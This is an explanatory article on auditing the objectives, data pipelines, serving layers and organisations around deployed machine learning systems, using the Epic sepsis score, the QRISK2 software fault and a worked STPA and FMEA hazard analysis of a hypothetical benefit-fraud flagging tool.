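# Failures outside the model: auditing the objectives, data pipelines and organisations behind deployed machine learning

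## What surrounds a machine learning model, and how those layers can fail

Machine learning is a way of making software by fitting a mathematical function to examples, whereas in older methods programmers wrote out the rules. The fitted function, called the learned model, turns inputs, such as a patient's blood pressure and laboratory results, into an output, such as a risk score. The deployed system consists of the model, the people who choose what it should predict, the software that brings it data and displays its outputs, the staff who act on those outputs, and the organisation that decides when to release, change or withdraw it. A system-level failure is harm or malfunction whose main causes lie in the parts of this system outside the model, even if the model does what its developers trained it to do.

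Nobody knows what share of failures begin outside the model. Vardhan (2026), in *Why Most AI Failures Are Systems Failures, Not Model Failures*, says most do but gives no counts. Counting them would be hard with current monitoring practices. Naveed, Pasquini and colleagues (2026), in *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production*, reviewed 94 academic and industry sources and found none that monitored the whole system. Most of the attention went to inference, the step from a prepared input to the model's output. Of the 78 sources that offered a method or tool, only nine evaluated it in live use, and 45 gave no formal evaluation.

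### One score, from its target to its off switch

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and early treatment saves lives. Epic Systems, a supplier of electronic health records, offers US hospitals a score that warns clinicians of sepsis. Epic released the second version in 2022 and counted 731 hospitals using it by August 2025. The system is a good one to follow from end to end because two outside studies have examined it. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) examined 227,091 hospital encounters at four health systems. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026) examined 31,951 hospitalisations at three hospitals around Boston.

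The system begins with an objective, which is what its developers want it to achieve, expressed as a target, a metric or a reward. Here the aim is to catch sepsis early enough to treat it. Developers can't train a model on that aim directly, so they pick a target, the recorded quantity that the model learns to predict. For this score, according to Tuttle and colleagues, the target is a pattern in the medical record: a clinician orders a culture of some body fluid, orders antibiotics, and the patient's organ-function score worsens by two points or more. Such a target is a proxy, a measurable quantity that people use in place of the thing they care about. It is imperfect because it does not count patients with sepsis whom nobody cultures or treats. For chatbots and other systems that train on graded attempts, the equivalent of the target is a reward signal, a score that makes some outputs more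 likely than others.

The next layer is the data pipeline, which collects, labels, cleans, joins and delivers data to the model. It runs first on years of stored records to supply the training data, and then live on whatever nurses and laboratories have entered so far. Training fits the model to the stored records. Epic's second version is a collection of decision trees, each of which corrects errors left by the earlier ones. All four health systems in the larger study retuned it on data from their own past patients before switching it on.

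The serving layer is the software and hardware that run the trained model for users, including routing, prompts, caches and default settings. In this case it computes a score from 0 to 100 for every patient every 15 minutes and raises an alert when the score passes a threshold. Each health system has to set its own threshold. Wong and colleagues found that catching 60% of sepsis cases took a threshold of 14 at the University of Michigan and 37 at Emory Healthcare in Georgia. They also report that 30% of the sepsis cases at Michigan fell outside the model's recommended use, because Epic advises against relying on first-hour scores for patients who have no blood count yet.

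A nurse or doctor then reads the alert, examines the patient, and orders treatment or dismisses the warning. Their orders go into the record, which can create a feedback loop, where a system's outputs alter the data it is later trained or judged on. If an alert prompts a doctor to order a culture and antibiotics, those orders help create the entries that count as sepsis. Wong and colleagues looked for this effect and found that recorded sepsis rates stayed in line with past ones. That is some reassurance, but the older version had already been raising alerts at all four sites, so the comparison cannot show how introducing alerts affects the record.

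The layer above the wards is the organisation, whose managers buy the score, decide whether to test it locally, set the threshold and can switch it off. Their choices matter as much as the developer's. More than 100 organisations were still using the first version of the score in August 2025, even though several outside studies had found that it performed poorly.

Systems built on language models have the same layers, and some add what Naveed and colleagues call the agentic layer, the software that lets a model plan, keep a memory and operate tools over many steps. A monitor that checks only the final answer can miss an unsafe action that the system took to reach a correct result.

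### Three kinds of failure, and what a model test can find

A model may be bad at its task. Developers check for this with an evaluation, a repeatable test that scores a model or system before or after release. They usually test on held-out data, records they keep out of training so that the model cannot score well by memorising them.

The simplest measure is accuracy, the share of predictions that are right, but it misleads when the event is rare. Sepsis occurred in 3.3% of the hospitalisations that Tuttle and colleagues studied, so a program that never raised an alert would be right 96.7% of the time without detecting a single case. The real score, at a threshold of 25, caught 62% of the sepsis cases and correctly gave no alert for 87.6% of the other stays. Its accuracy was about 87%, lower than that of the program that never raised an alert.

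Researchers therefore prefer the AUC, short for area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (some write AUROC). The curve plots, for every possible threshold, the share of true cases caught against the share of non-cases that set off a false alarm. The area beneath it has a simple meaning:

The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis has a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it, with ties counting as half.

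A coin toss gives an AUC of 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. The AUC always compares one case with one non-case, so it does not depend on how rare the disease is. This makes it useful for comparing models but a poor guide to what a ward will experience. The Boston study calls its AUC of 0.86 excellent, yet only 14.5% of the stays with an alert involved sepsis, or about 650 true alerts against 3,800 false ones. *Transforming sepsis management*, a review of such tools, therefore asks for this percentage, the positive predictive value, at the threshold clinicians would use.

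Tests of this kind did show that the first version of Epic's score performed worse than Epic had reported. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* pooled outside studies covering 922,754 patients or encounters and found an AUC of 0.65, whereas Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83 from three sites. Results also varied greatly between hospitals, so even a test for this plainest kind of failure has to use data from the place where people will use the model.

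A model may also do the wrong task well. Held-out data cannot reveal this, because the test uses the same target as the training, including any mistake in it. The best-known case is a score that used health costs as a proxy for medical need and so underrated the needs of Black patients, as Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026) recount in *Unsafe at any AUC*. The textbook chapter *From Models to Systems* describes a milder case at the hotel site Booking.com. The company ran A/B tests, which give randomly chosen users a new version and compare them with users of the old one. Models that predicted travellers' preferences more accurately did not reliably raise bookings, and some lowered them. The team guessed that customers found the suggestions creepy, but nobody established the cause.

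The sepsis score could have had this fault. A model can predict recorded sepsis very well by picking up signs that a doctor already suspects it, and the first version did use antibiotic orders as an input. Wong and colleagues therefore ran a second test to see whether the score could predict sepsis before clinicians suspected it, counting only scores from before the first antibiotic, lactate or culture order. The second version's AUC fell slightly, from 0.82–0.92 to 0.80–0.90 across the sites, but the first version did not maintain its performance, a weakness the original test had not revealed.

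In the remaining kind of failure, the model is good but something around it is faulty. QRISK2 is a statistical formula that British family doctors use to estimate a patient's chance of a heart attack or stroke over the next ten years. The software company TPP had built it into SystmOne, a program for keeping patient records. In April 2016 TPP found errors in the mapping between the codes in those records and the calculator's inputs, which a test of the formula alone would not have caught. According to the health service's letter to doctors, printed in Pulse's *In full*, scores might have been wrong as far back as 2009 whenever the software filled in the form from the record. A doctor who cleared the form and typed the data in by hand got a correct score. NHS England's *Enhanced service specification (TPP) QRISK2 patient assessment programme* (2017) adds that the online calculator and the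 versions in other companies' software did not have this fault.

It is less clear how much harm followed. Digital Health's *QRisk2 in TPP “fixed” but up to 270,000 patients affected* (2016) gives the scale in its headline, while the medicines and devices regulator, the MHRA (2016), judged the overall risk to be low. These can both be true, because the letter describes the average error as relatively small, with the danger concentrated among patients whom it moved across the treatment threshold, by then a 10% risk for statins. Doctors did not control whether the tool was switched off. TPP disabled it at the regulator's direction, as Pulse's *Practices blocked from using CV risk tool on IT system following errors* reported.

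Ötles, Oh and colleagues (2021), in *Mind the Performance Gap*, put a number on this kind of loss. Their model predicts which patients at the University of Michigan's hospital will catch a particular gut infection. They ran it live for a year, then waited and drew the same patients' data again from the research warehouse, where staff had had time to complete and tidy the records. This let them split the drop in AUC since the previous year's test into two parts:

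total drop = (last year's warehouse data − this year's warehouse data) + (this year's warehouse data − this year's live data)

0.011 = (0.778 − 0.783) + (0.783 − 0.767) = −0.005 + 0.016

The live pipeline accounted for the whole drop, and the passage of time for none of it. The pipeline's effect was small and not statistically significant, and time mattered more for a different measure, the accuracy of the stated probabilities. But the average over 26,864 encounters hides a few patients whose scores were badly wrong. The live pipeline failed on 10 of 356 days, and of the 46 encounters with the largest differences between the two scores, 41 had many days without a run.

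### Accidents in which nothing breaks

The QRISK2 fault was a defect that somebody could find and repair, but safety engineers have long studied accidents that happen without such a defect. Leveson and Thomas (2018), in *STPA Handbook*, describe a car-hire firm in Washington state that fitted its cars with an anti-theft device, which disabled any car that moved while its engine was off. Every part worked as its makers intended, but when customers took the cars on ferries, the ferries' movement triggered the device. The cars were disabled, and the ferry service stopped until enough tow trucks arrived.

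Hospital alerts can combine in much the same way. Many hospitals let staff mute a patient's alerts for some hours, which is sensible when most of them are false. Tuttle and colleagues simulated an eight-hour mute. When they scored the model hour by hour on whether sepsis followed within eight hours, its AUC fell from 0.86 to 0.62. Adding the mute lowered it to 0.53, hardly better than chance. Their explanation is that patients who later develop sepsis often set off a false alarm early, and the mute then blocks the alert that would have mattered. The size of the drop may not be typical, since the study is a preprint from one hospital group that used the untuned version of the score. Wong and colleagues used tuned versions and a 12-hour window, without muting, and found hour-to-hour performance between 0.75 and 0.85.

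In such cases, engineers look for hazards, which are states of the whole system that can lead to harm under some conditions. *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (2022) takes this idea from Leveson's work. Hazard analysis lists these states in advance. A muted alarm beside a deteriorating patient is a hazard even if a nurse happens to walk past. *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (2025) criticises current AI practice using another principle from Leveson, that a reliable component is neither sufficient nor necessary for safety. The ferries show why it is not sufficient. To show why it is not necessary, *From Models to Systems* gives the example of a toaster whose model sometimes misjudges the toasting time. However bad the model is, a cheap thermal fuse keeps the toaster from burning down the kitchen.

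Engineers also distinguish verification from validation. Verification, as NASA defines it, shows that a product meets its requirements. Validation shows that it does what people need it to do in the place where they will use it. A hospital verifies its sepsis score by confirming that a score appears every 15 minutes and that alerts fire at the chosen threshold. To validate it, the hospital would have to show that patients get treatment sooner, or survive more often, than they would have without it. Medical statisticians use "validation" more narrowly, to mean testing predictions on new patients. The four-site study is a validation only in this narrower sense. According to the paper, it did not aim to measure effects on outcomes such as deaths.

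Kroll and colleagues doubt that either check is enough, since both test a product against conditions that somebody anticipated. NASA's answer is an end-to-end test, which runs complete scenarios through all the connected parts, including users. This would have caught the muting problem, but it would have caught the ferry problem only if someone at the car-hire firm had thought to include ferries in a scenario.

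### What an audit is

An audit is a structured check of a system or organisation against stated criteria, with recorded evidence. Without such criteria, an auditor can report unusual findings but has no basis for calling them wrong. *Show Me You Comply... Without Showing Me Anything* (2025) stresses that the standard must exist before the audit, and sorts standards into technical specifications, legal requirements and voluntary ethical principles.

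An audit can examine a model, a process or an organisation. An audit of a model tests its outputs. For the sepsis score, an auditor would compute the AUC and the share of alerts that were true on the hospital's own patients. An audit of a process examines how people build, deliver and change the system. The auditor would ask how the hospital chose its threshold, who approved the move to the second version, and whether anyone had compared the live data with the data used in testing. An audit of an organisation examines authority and accountability, such as who may switch the score off and whether bad news would reach that person. *Can AI be Auditable?* (2025) points out that the European Union's AI Act already leans towards these wider audits because it requires data management practices, technical documentation and stored logs.

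Auditing only one layer leaves a gap. *Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing* (2026) concludes that evidence about a model cannot by itself establish that the deployed system is robust. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) finds that audits of system controls cannot show whether deployment was right given what the model can do, and that governance audits, which are cheap because they rely on interviews and documents, can miss how the system actually works. For example, a hospital committee could keep careful minutes while overseeing a score that nobody had tested. *Auditing large language models* (2023) holds that audits at different levels give real assurance only when auditors coordinate them.

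### The order of an auditor's work

Auditors do best to start with the system's purpose and the harm it could cause, because if they start with the software, they can't tell a harmless defect from a dangerous one. The QRISK2 scores near the treatment threshold are an example. The steps that follow are in rough order, and auditors may need to return to an earlier step after a finding at a later one.

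1. Map the whole system, people included, and list the hazards.
2. Check whether the target stands for what people want from the system.
3. Find out what happens when training or management pushes hard on a metric.
4. Audit the data and the training pipeline.
5. Audit the serving layer, using the inputs that the live model really gets.
6. Test whether the system's outputs distort the data that will later train or judge it.
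7. Test whether the people who review outputs catch the errors.
8. Trace responsibilities and incentives, and the path a warning takes to someone who can stop the system.
9. If a failure has already happened, work back through the layers to find which of them caused it.
10. Judge the audit itself: who chose the auditor, what the auditor could see, and whether the evidence supports the conclusions.

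## Mapping the system and listing how it could cause harm

The auditor's first task is to draw the system and use the drawing to work out what to check. Engineers in aviation, defence and nuclear power do this with System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA). The standard text on STPA is Leveson and Thomas's handbook, which describes the stranded ferries. In an older method, Failure Mode and Effects Analysis (FMEA), the analyst starts from the system's parts and works out how each could fail.

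STPA is based on STAMP (Systems-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes), Leveson's account of how accidents happen. Older methods treat an accident as a chain of failures, such as moisture corroding a metal tank until it bursts and fragments hit somebody. Under STAMP, an accident happens when the people and machines in charge of a system fail to keep it within safe limits. A broken part can cause that, but so can a sensible command based on wrong information. The Mars Polar Lander's leg sensors gave false signals as the legs unfolded. Engineers expected those signals, but nobody had put them into the software's requirements. The software treated one as a sign of touchdown and shut off the engines 40 metres above the surface.

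An invented example will show the steps. A city pays housing benefit, and every night a model scores each claim on how likely it is to contain an error or fraud. When a score passes a threshold, the tool flags the claim and holds the next payment until a caseworker has reviewed the claim. The city's benefits manager sets the threshold, and a private company supplies monthly pay records. Governments have run real tools of this kind.

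### Losses, hazards and constraints

A loss is any outcome that the people with a stake in the system find unacceptable. It can be a death or an injury, but also lost money, privacy or reputation. To find the losses, the auditor lists the stakeholders and asks what each of them values. The city's list might begin like this:

- L1: A household that is entitled to benefit cannot pay for rent or food.
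- L2: The city loses money on claims that do not meet the rules.

Neither loss mentions the model or any other part of the system. Leveson and Thomas advise against naming parts or causes this early because doing so narrows the search.

The next list is of hazards, the system states that could lead to those losses:

- H1: The city withholds payment from an eligible claimant past the day the rent is due (leads to L1).
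- H2: The city keeps paying a claim that no longer meets the rules (leads to L2).

H1 does not always cause harm, since a household with savings can wait. The city can't control anyone's savings, but it can control its own payments, so it should act on the hazard. "The model is inaccurate" and "the pay records are late" are possible causes of H1, so they belong in the later steps rather than on this list. Leveson and Thomas suggest listing about seven to ten hazards and never using the word "unsafe" in one, because the list is supposed to define "unsafe".

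Each hazard, turned round, gives a constraint, which is a condition the system has to meet:

- C1: The city must pay every eligible claimant by the day the rent is due.
- C2: The city must stop paying a claim once it no longer meets the rules.

A constraint can also cover what happens after a hazard occurs. For example, if the city misses a payment to an eligible claimant, it must notice and pay within two days. Constraints give the auditor criteria, but they can conflict. Holding every doubtful payment would help with C2 and break C1. Somebody at the city has struck a balance between them, perhaps without realising it, and the auditor should find out who.

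### Drawing who controls what

STPA's diagram shows controllers, which are the people, organisations or programs that make decisions about something else. Those with the most authority go at the top. Arrows pointing down are control actions, such as commands and settings, and arrows pointing up are feedback. Each controller also has a process model, its picture of the thing it controls, and accidents often start when that picture is wrong. In words, the city's diagram looks like this:

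| Controller | Control actions | What they act on | Feedback to the controller |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benefits manager | Sets the threshold and staff numbers; can pause the tool | The flagging tool and the caseworkers | Reviews finished each week; money recovered |
| Flagging tool | Flags a claim and holds its next payment | Payments | Caseworkers' decisions, once a year, when the city retrains the model |
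| Caseworkers | Release a held payment or end the claim | Payments | Claimants' documents and phone calls |
| Pay-data company | Sends and corrects pay records | The records that the tool reads | None |

The diagram alone can expose faults. In this example, the tribunal that hears appeals reports to the city's lawyers, so the manager never learns how many eligible people went unpaid. Nobody tells the pay-data company about its errors.

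Leveson and Thomas say that mislabelling information as a control action rarely matters, because an analyst who misses a problem when looking at control actions will find it again when looking at feedback. The map can therefore show the company as a controller, even though it arguably only supplies information. They also warn that an arrow shows only that someone can send a command. Later steps examine whether anyone obeys it.

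Machine learning makes the diagram harder to draw. *From Silos to Systems* (Rismani, Dobbe and Moon, 2024) adapts STPA for machine learning in a guideline called PHASE (Process-oriented Hazard Analysis for AI Systems). They point out that software can move up the hierarchy without any change to its code. If a hospital starts requiring doctors to act on a medical alert they were free to ignore, the software goes from advising the doctors to, in effect, controlling them. The same would happen in the city if the manager told caseworkers to end every claim that scored above 95.

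PHASE also asks analysts to draw how developers collect data and build the model, as well as how people use it. *STPA for Learning-Enabled Systems* (Qi, Dong and colleagues, 2023) surveyed 31 studies that applied STPA to systems with machine learning, mostly vehicles, ships and robots. Only two of the studies covered development as well as operation. With an analysis limited to operation, the city could learn that its tool flags the wrong people, but could not trace the fault to the training data.

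### Four ways a command can be unsafe

The analyst now takes each control action in turn and asks when it would lead to a hazard. It can do so in four ways: somebody gives the command when they should not, fails to give it, gives it at the wrong time, or keeps it up for too long or too short a time. Leveson and Thomas write each unsafe action in five parts, which are the controller, the kind of error, the action, the context and the hazard. The city's list would include these:

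| Kind | Controller and action | Context | Hazard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Given wrongly | The flagging tool holds a payment | when the claimant is eligible | H1 |
| Not given | The pay-data company does not send a correction | when an employer has amended a pay record | H1, H2 |
| Mistimed | The manager lowers the threshold | before extra caseworkers have started work | H1 |
| Wrong duration | A caseworker keeps a payment on hold | after the claimant has proved eligibility | H1 |

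The context matters most, because designers would never have included a command that was unsafe in every context. The context has to describe the actual conditions. An analyst who writes "The manager lowers the threshold, wrongly thinking there are enough staff" mixes the unsafe action with one possible reason for it, and may not look for other reasons.

The analyst also keeps an action on the list even when a safeguard exists, because STPA assumes the worst case. A wrongful hold, for example, stays even though claimants can appeal, since appeals can be slow and some claimants won't know how to make one. The analyst has to check the appeals process too.

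### From loss scenarios to checks

The last step is to write loss scenarios, which explain how each unsafe action could happen. In some, the controller makes a bad choice because of missing feedback, a wrong process model or a poor rule. In others, it issues the right command, but the command has no effect.

The manager's change to the threshold can cause harm even when the tool, the caseworkers and the manager's weekly report all work as designed. Suppose the caseworkers can review 500 claims a week and the tool flags 400. The manager lowers the threshold, expecting new staff soon, and the tool begins to flag 700. The queue then grows by 200 claims a week. After five weeks 1,000 are waiting, which is two weeks' work, and some holds last past the day rent is due. Meanwhile the weekly report shows finished reviews rising from 400 to 500, so the change looks like a success.

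The pay correction could go missing in two ways. The company might not send it, because the contract requires only monthly totals. Or the company might send it promptly, but the city's import program might discard it as a duplicate because it has the same reference number as the original.

Each scenario gives the auditor something to check:

- Ask for the number and age of held payments, as well as the number of reviews finished.
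- Send a test correction through the pay-data feed and see whether the claim's score changes.
- Compare successful appeals with the tool's flags for the same months.
- Time how long caseworkers take to release a payment after a claimant proves eligibility.

Writing scenarios is the least structured part of the method. *STPA Step 4 Building Scenarios* (Thomas, 2025) proposes a more formal procedure, partly because new practitioners may get stuck and partly to help reviewers find gaps.

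### Starting from the parts

FMEA goes in the opposite direction, from the parts up to the whole. Sulaman, Beer and colleagues (2017), in *Comparison of the FMEA and STPA safety analysis methods*, describe five steps. The analyst splits the system into components, writes down what each is for, lists how it could fail with the causes and effects, scores each failure, and chooses countermeasures. The score is a product of three ranks:

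risk priority number = severity × occurrence × detectability

In their version each rank runs from 1 to 5, so the product runs from 1 to 125. A high detectability rank normally means a fault is hard to detect. Their paper prints the scale the other way round, which would push the faults that existing checks catch most easily towards the top of the list. Anyone who inherits an FMEA should check which way its detectability scale runs before trusting the order.

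With the usual scale, three rows for the city might look like this:

| Component and failure | Effect | Severity | Occurrence | Detectability | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Record matching merges two people with the same name and birth date | The tool holds an eligible person's payment | 4 | 2 | 5 | 40 |
| Letter printing uses an old phone number | Claimants have to look up the right one | 2 | 4 | 3 | 24 |
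| Pay-data import reads pence as pounds | The tool holds payments to most working claimants | 5 | 2 | 2 | 20 |

The record-matching fault is a useful finding. The STPA diagram included matching in the arrow that carries pay records to the tool, so nothing in the diagram pointed to the fault. A careful analyst might still have found it while writing scenarios. FMEA gives every component its own rows, so the analyst has to consider matching.

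However, FMEA would probably miss the growing queue, because no component fails and so there is no obvious row for it. An analyst could write "caseworkers are too slow", but the caseworkers work at their normal speed. The queue grows because of the manager's setting combined with the size of the staff. Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, passed over FMEA for this reason when they studied AI agents inside a developer's own company.

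Another problem is that the scores put a misprinted phone number above a fault that could leave most of the city's working claimants without rent money. The ranks show only order, but multiplying them treats them as amounts. On Sulaman and colleagues' scale, occurrence rank 1 stands for a probability of 0.01% and rank 5 for 50%. A fault at rank 5 is 5,000 times as likely as one at rank 1, but the higher rank makes the product only five times as large. The severity ranks similarly understate the difference between a wasted phone call and an eviction.

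Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, give a formula that uses real quantities:

risk ≈ probability of a violation × average severity when one occurs

This is sounder, but it needs data that a new system rarely has. They note that AI incident reports seldom record how much people used the system, so nobody can turn a count of incidents into a rate. They also warn that most failures of AI agents are harmless and a few are catastrophic, so an average is unreliable until some of the catastrophic ones have happened. An auditor should look at every failure with the top severity rank, whatever its product, and use the product only to sort the rest.

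### Which method finds more

Leveson and Thomas say that in every comparison STPA found all the scenarios that older methods found, and many more. Their evidence is a set of workshop presentations, but their handbook gives no figures from them. Teikari, who reviewed the methods for a Finnish research institute in 2014, says more cautiously that in some systems STPA found faults that the older methods had missed.

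Sulaman and colleagues' own comparison does not support the stronger claim. One of them applied STPA to a car's collision-avoidance system, which warns the driver and then brakes by itself. Another applied FMEA to the same system without seeing the first results. STPA produced 22 hazards and FMEA 21. Eight of the FMEA hazards were missing from the STPA list. The paper reports that nine STPA hazards were missing from the FMEA list, but its matching table shows 11, because two STPA hazards each correspond to two FMEA entries. STPA gave more detailed causes, especially for communication errors.

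The study had only one analyst per method, so it can't separate the effect of the method from that of the analyst. The STPA analyst also rated a missing collision warning as negligible on the grounds that the automatic brakes would step in, which is the kind of reasoning the STPA handbook rules out. Neither analyst listed a single human error, even though the system waits for a driver to respond. The paper suggests that the system involves too little human input for such hazards to appear.

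### Trials on machine learning

The evidence on machine learning shows that people can apply these methods to it. It says much less about whether doing so prevents harm.

Rismani and colleagues built PHASE from three case studies. For a Dutch model that predicts sepsis in premature babies, Rismani met the developer and a data scientist once and otherwise relied on a published paper. For a Canadian insulin-dosing system, she met two researchers monthly for eight months. For image generators that artists use to make storyboards, she interviewed eight people and ran a workshop with 15. She carried out all three analyses herself, and her co-authors reviewed them. The team produced nine control diagrams but did not report how many hours the work took in total.

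Testing a model would not have produced some of the findings. In the image-generator case, the developers trained on data that another group had already collected, and the two groups exchanged no feedback. In the sepsis case, an alert could pass an accuracy test and still lead to a wrong diagnosis if the doctor misunderstood it. The team also found a kind of loss scenario that it considers particular to AI, in which retraining or wider use changes what a system can do faster than its safeguards change. The lead author checked the hazards against the literature and with experts, but nobody ran FMEA on the same systems or compared the lists with later accidents.

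The usual complaint about these methods is the effort they take. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025) recommends that an AI company begin with one or two people working on a single threat. It estimates that someone who already works in system safety could learn the method in a few weeks, and that later analyses could reuse parts of the first. These estimates are for a proposed trial, so the actual effort could be greater. *From plane crashes to algorithmic harm* (2022) reports interviews with practitioners about using both methods on machine learning, but the interviewees had only about five minutes' introduction to each method and ten minutes to discuss it, so their opinions are little help either.

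Language models can do much of the writing. Hong, Timperley and Kästner (2025), in *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design*, used OpenAI's GPT-4o to help analyse a chatbot that recommends hiking trails. They identified 20 groups of stakeholders, 145 losses and 1,159 hazards. Identifying the hazards took a few minutes and cost less than two dollars. The model then merged the hazards into 50 under a person's supervision.

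Some of these were useful, such as the chatbot sending walkers into ecologically sensitive areas or onto trails in dangerous conditions, which the authors had not thought of. But 50 is far more than the seven to ten that Leveson and Thomas recommend, and some entries are not hazards by their definition. "System lacks a centralized dashboard", for instance, describes a missing safeguard. People still had to decide which hazards mattered, and the authors designed safeguards for only three. The authors did not compare the draft with an expert's list, so the trial shows that drafting takes little effort but not how much the draft missed. Newer models may write better drafts, but people will still have to judge them.

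The tools also introduce hazards. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) applied STPA to this kind of software and found, for example, that somebody could steer the whole analysis by tampering with the system description. For FMEA, the review *AI- and Ontology-Based Enhancements to FMEA for Advanced Systems Engineering* (2025) finds that language models speed up the writing but give inconsistent ranks for severity, occurrence and detection. An auditor can reasonably let a language model suggest rows for the table but should rank them without it.

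Pan and colleagues propose an adaptation of FMEA, called AI-FMEA, that sorts failures into four levels: technical components, the loop in which an agent plans and acts, the agent's conduct, and the wider network and its governance. Their table lists 12 failure modes with typical causes, warning signs and controls. For stale or poisoned memory in an AI agent, one warning sign is an unsupported statement that keeps coming back, and one control is to filter what enters the memory. The table has no columns for the three ranks, so it avoids the problem with multiplying them but leaves the auditor to decide which failures to address first.

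The higher levels cover some interactions that ordinary FMEA would miss, and the table is a handy checklist for an auditor with little time. However, it is still a proposal. The paper had no participants, and its case studies test statistical models of reliability, not whether the table helps anyone find failures. *The ML FMEA in Action* (2026) describes a separate open-source version for machine learning as proven in practice, but that is its developers' own assessment.

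### Hazards that nobody imagines

Leveson and Thomas partly answer the objection that analysts will find only the hazards they can imagine. They call the four kinds of unsafe action provably complete, because somebody either gives a command or doesn't, and if they do, the command, its timing or its duration can be wrong. Checking every control action against these four kinds makes analysts ask questions they would not otherwise have asked. But the proof does not guarantee that the diagram includes every controller, or that the analyst will think of every context in which a command is dangerous.

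The best test would be to give analysts a system that has had an accident, without telling them about the accident. Leveson and Thomas say that in some such trials only STPA found the cause, but their handbook gives no details.

The collision-avoidance study allows a rough estimate of how much two analysts can miss. Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by marking one catch, releasing it, and counting how many marked fish turn up in the next. The same sum works for two lists of hazards. Once the double entries are merged, STPA found 22 hazards and FMEA 19, with 11 in common:

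estimated total = 22 × 19 ÷ 11 = 38

The two lists together contain 30 hazards, which suggests that both analysts missed about eight. The real number is probably higher, because the formula assumes that all hazards are equally easy to find, whereas both analysts will tend to find the obvious ones. The system was also fairly simple, which is partly why the authors chose it.

The objection is largely right, but it is also a reason to use more than one analyst. Carlucci and colleagues expect different people to draw different diagrams from the same sources, and Rismani and colleagues recommend using several analysts with different backgrounds and comparing their lists. The analysts should work separately at first, because the overlap between their lists then gives some idea of how many hazards remain to be found. Complaints and investigations of past accidents can reveal hazards that none of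 the analysts thought of.

Extra analysts help less if they all start from the same list of losses, because every hazard has to lead to a loss on that list. In the city, some eligible people might stop claiming because they fear being accused of fraud. H1 would not cover them, since they would have no payment to withhold, and a list drawn up by the benefits office could easily leave them out. PHASE argues that writing the losses down at least lets others see what is missing and object. For that to work, somebody has to show the list to claimants and the groups that advise them before the analysts start on the diagram.

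## Checking whether the system predicts the right thing

No city has a list of every benefit claim that contains fraud, so the housing benefit tool in the last section has to learn from caseworkers' decisions on the claims they investigated. Researchers use the term "problem formulation" for turning an aim into a target that a model can predict. This step often gets little scrutiny. *FairTargetSim* (2024) describes developers who take the target as given and managers who do not know what the choice of target implies.

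### How an aim becomes a target

Passi and Barocas (2019), in *Problem Formulation and Fairness*, followed one such choice from start to finish. One of them spent six months of 2017 working as a data scientist at a large US e-commerce company. A subsidiary, which they call CarCorp, sold car dealers the details of people with poor credit who wanted a loan. Its project manager wanted to improve the quality of these leads so that dealers would keep buying them. "Quality" then changed its meaning several times:

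1. A good lead is a person whom a dealer can finance.
2. Dealers have different rules, so the model should match each person to the dealer most likely to say yes. However, few dealers told CarCorp whom they had approved.
3. Dealers rely heavily on credit scores, so the model should predict the score. CarCorp had scores for about a tenth of its leads, and only as ranges, which overlapped because its suppliers drew them differently.
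4. A score above 500 makes approval much more likely, so the model should predict whether a person is above or below 500.

Many people fell between 476 and 525, on both sides of the cutoff, and the models could sort them little better than chance. CarCorp halted the project two months later.

Each step was reasonable, but the project ended up with a different question from the one it started with. CarCorp had wanted to know which dealer suited which person, but a person's credit score is the same for every dealer. When the project failed, a business analyst blamed the difficulty of telling one bad credit score from another and did not mention the difficulty of defining a good lead. If the model had worked, a test on held-out data would have shown only that it could predict credit scores, not whether dealers were happier.

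An auditor can write out the same kind of chain for any system and ask, at each link, who made the substitution, what evidence supported it and whom it might treat differently. Teams often choose a substitute because data for it are available. *Beyond Model Readiness* (Legara, Jose and Martinez, 2026) describes a team in a large public school system that switched to analysing recordings of children reading aloud because the data for its earlier plan did not exist. Such a change can be sensible if somebody checks that the new target still serves the original aim.

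### Testing the target as a measurement

Social scientists have long had to measure things that nobody can observe directly, such as intelligence or social class. Jacobs and Wallach (2019), in *Measurement and Fairness*, apply their methods to computer systems. The thing that people care about is a construct, and the way they measure it is an operationalisation. The two differ by an error:

recorded value = true value + error

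If the recorded values are too high as often as they are too low for everybody, the errors average out over many records. But men exaggerate their height on dating sites more often than women do, and by more, so even a million profiles would give the wrong height difference between the sexes. A model trained on a target with this kind of error learns the error too.

The first test is reliability, or whether measuring an unchanged thing twice gives the same answer. Britain's Universal Credit benefit system counted income over one-month windows. A person who received £1,000 on 30 March and again on 29 April could appear to earn £2,000 a month, and so lose benefits, even though every payment was recorded correctly. The developers could have found this problem by moving the start of the window and checking whether the measured income changed.

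Validity asks whether the measurement is of the right thing. It is a matter of degree, and Jacobs and Wallach divide it into seven aspects:

| Validity | Question | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Face | Do the values look plausible? | A New York teacher's effectiveness score went from 6 out of 100 to 96 in a year |
| Content | Does the target cover the whole construct and nothing else? | Arrests leave out crimes that lead to no arrest, and include false arrests |
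| Convergent | Does it agree with measures that have stood up to testing? | A teacher with excellent reviews from her principal, colleagues and pupils' parents got a low score |
| Discriminant | Does it follow something it should not? | A measure of social class that matched gender perfectly would be suspect |
| Predictive | Does it predict related facts that played no part in building it? | Patients with equal predicted costs should be about equally ill |
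| Hypothesis | Does it fit what researchers already believe? | People of lower social class should tend to have worse health |
| Consequential | What happens when people use it? | Ranking patients by cost can steer help to those who already get care |

Convergent validity can be misleading. For example, two crime scores that both use arrests will agree with each other because they share the same fault. Predictive validity is often the easiest to test. *Toward Operationalizing Pipeline-aware ML Fairness* (2023) explains that it only requires checking whether the proposed target predicts other related outcomes.

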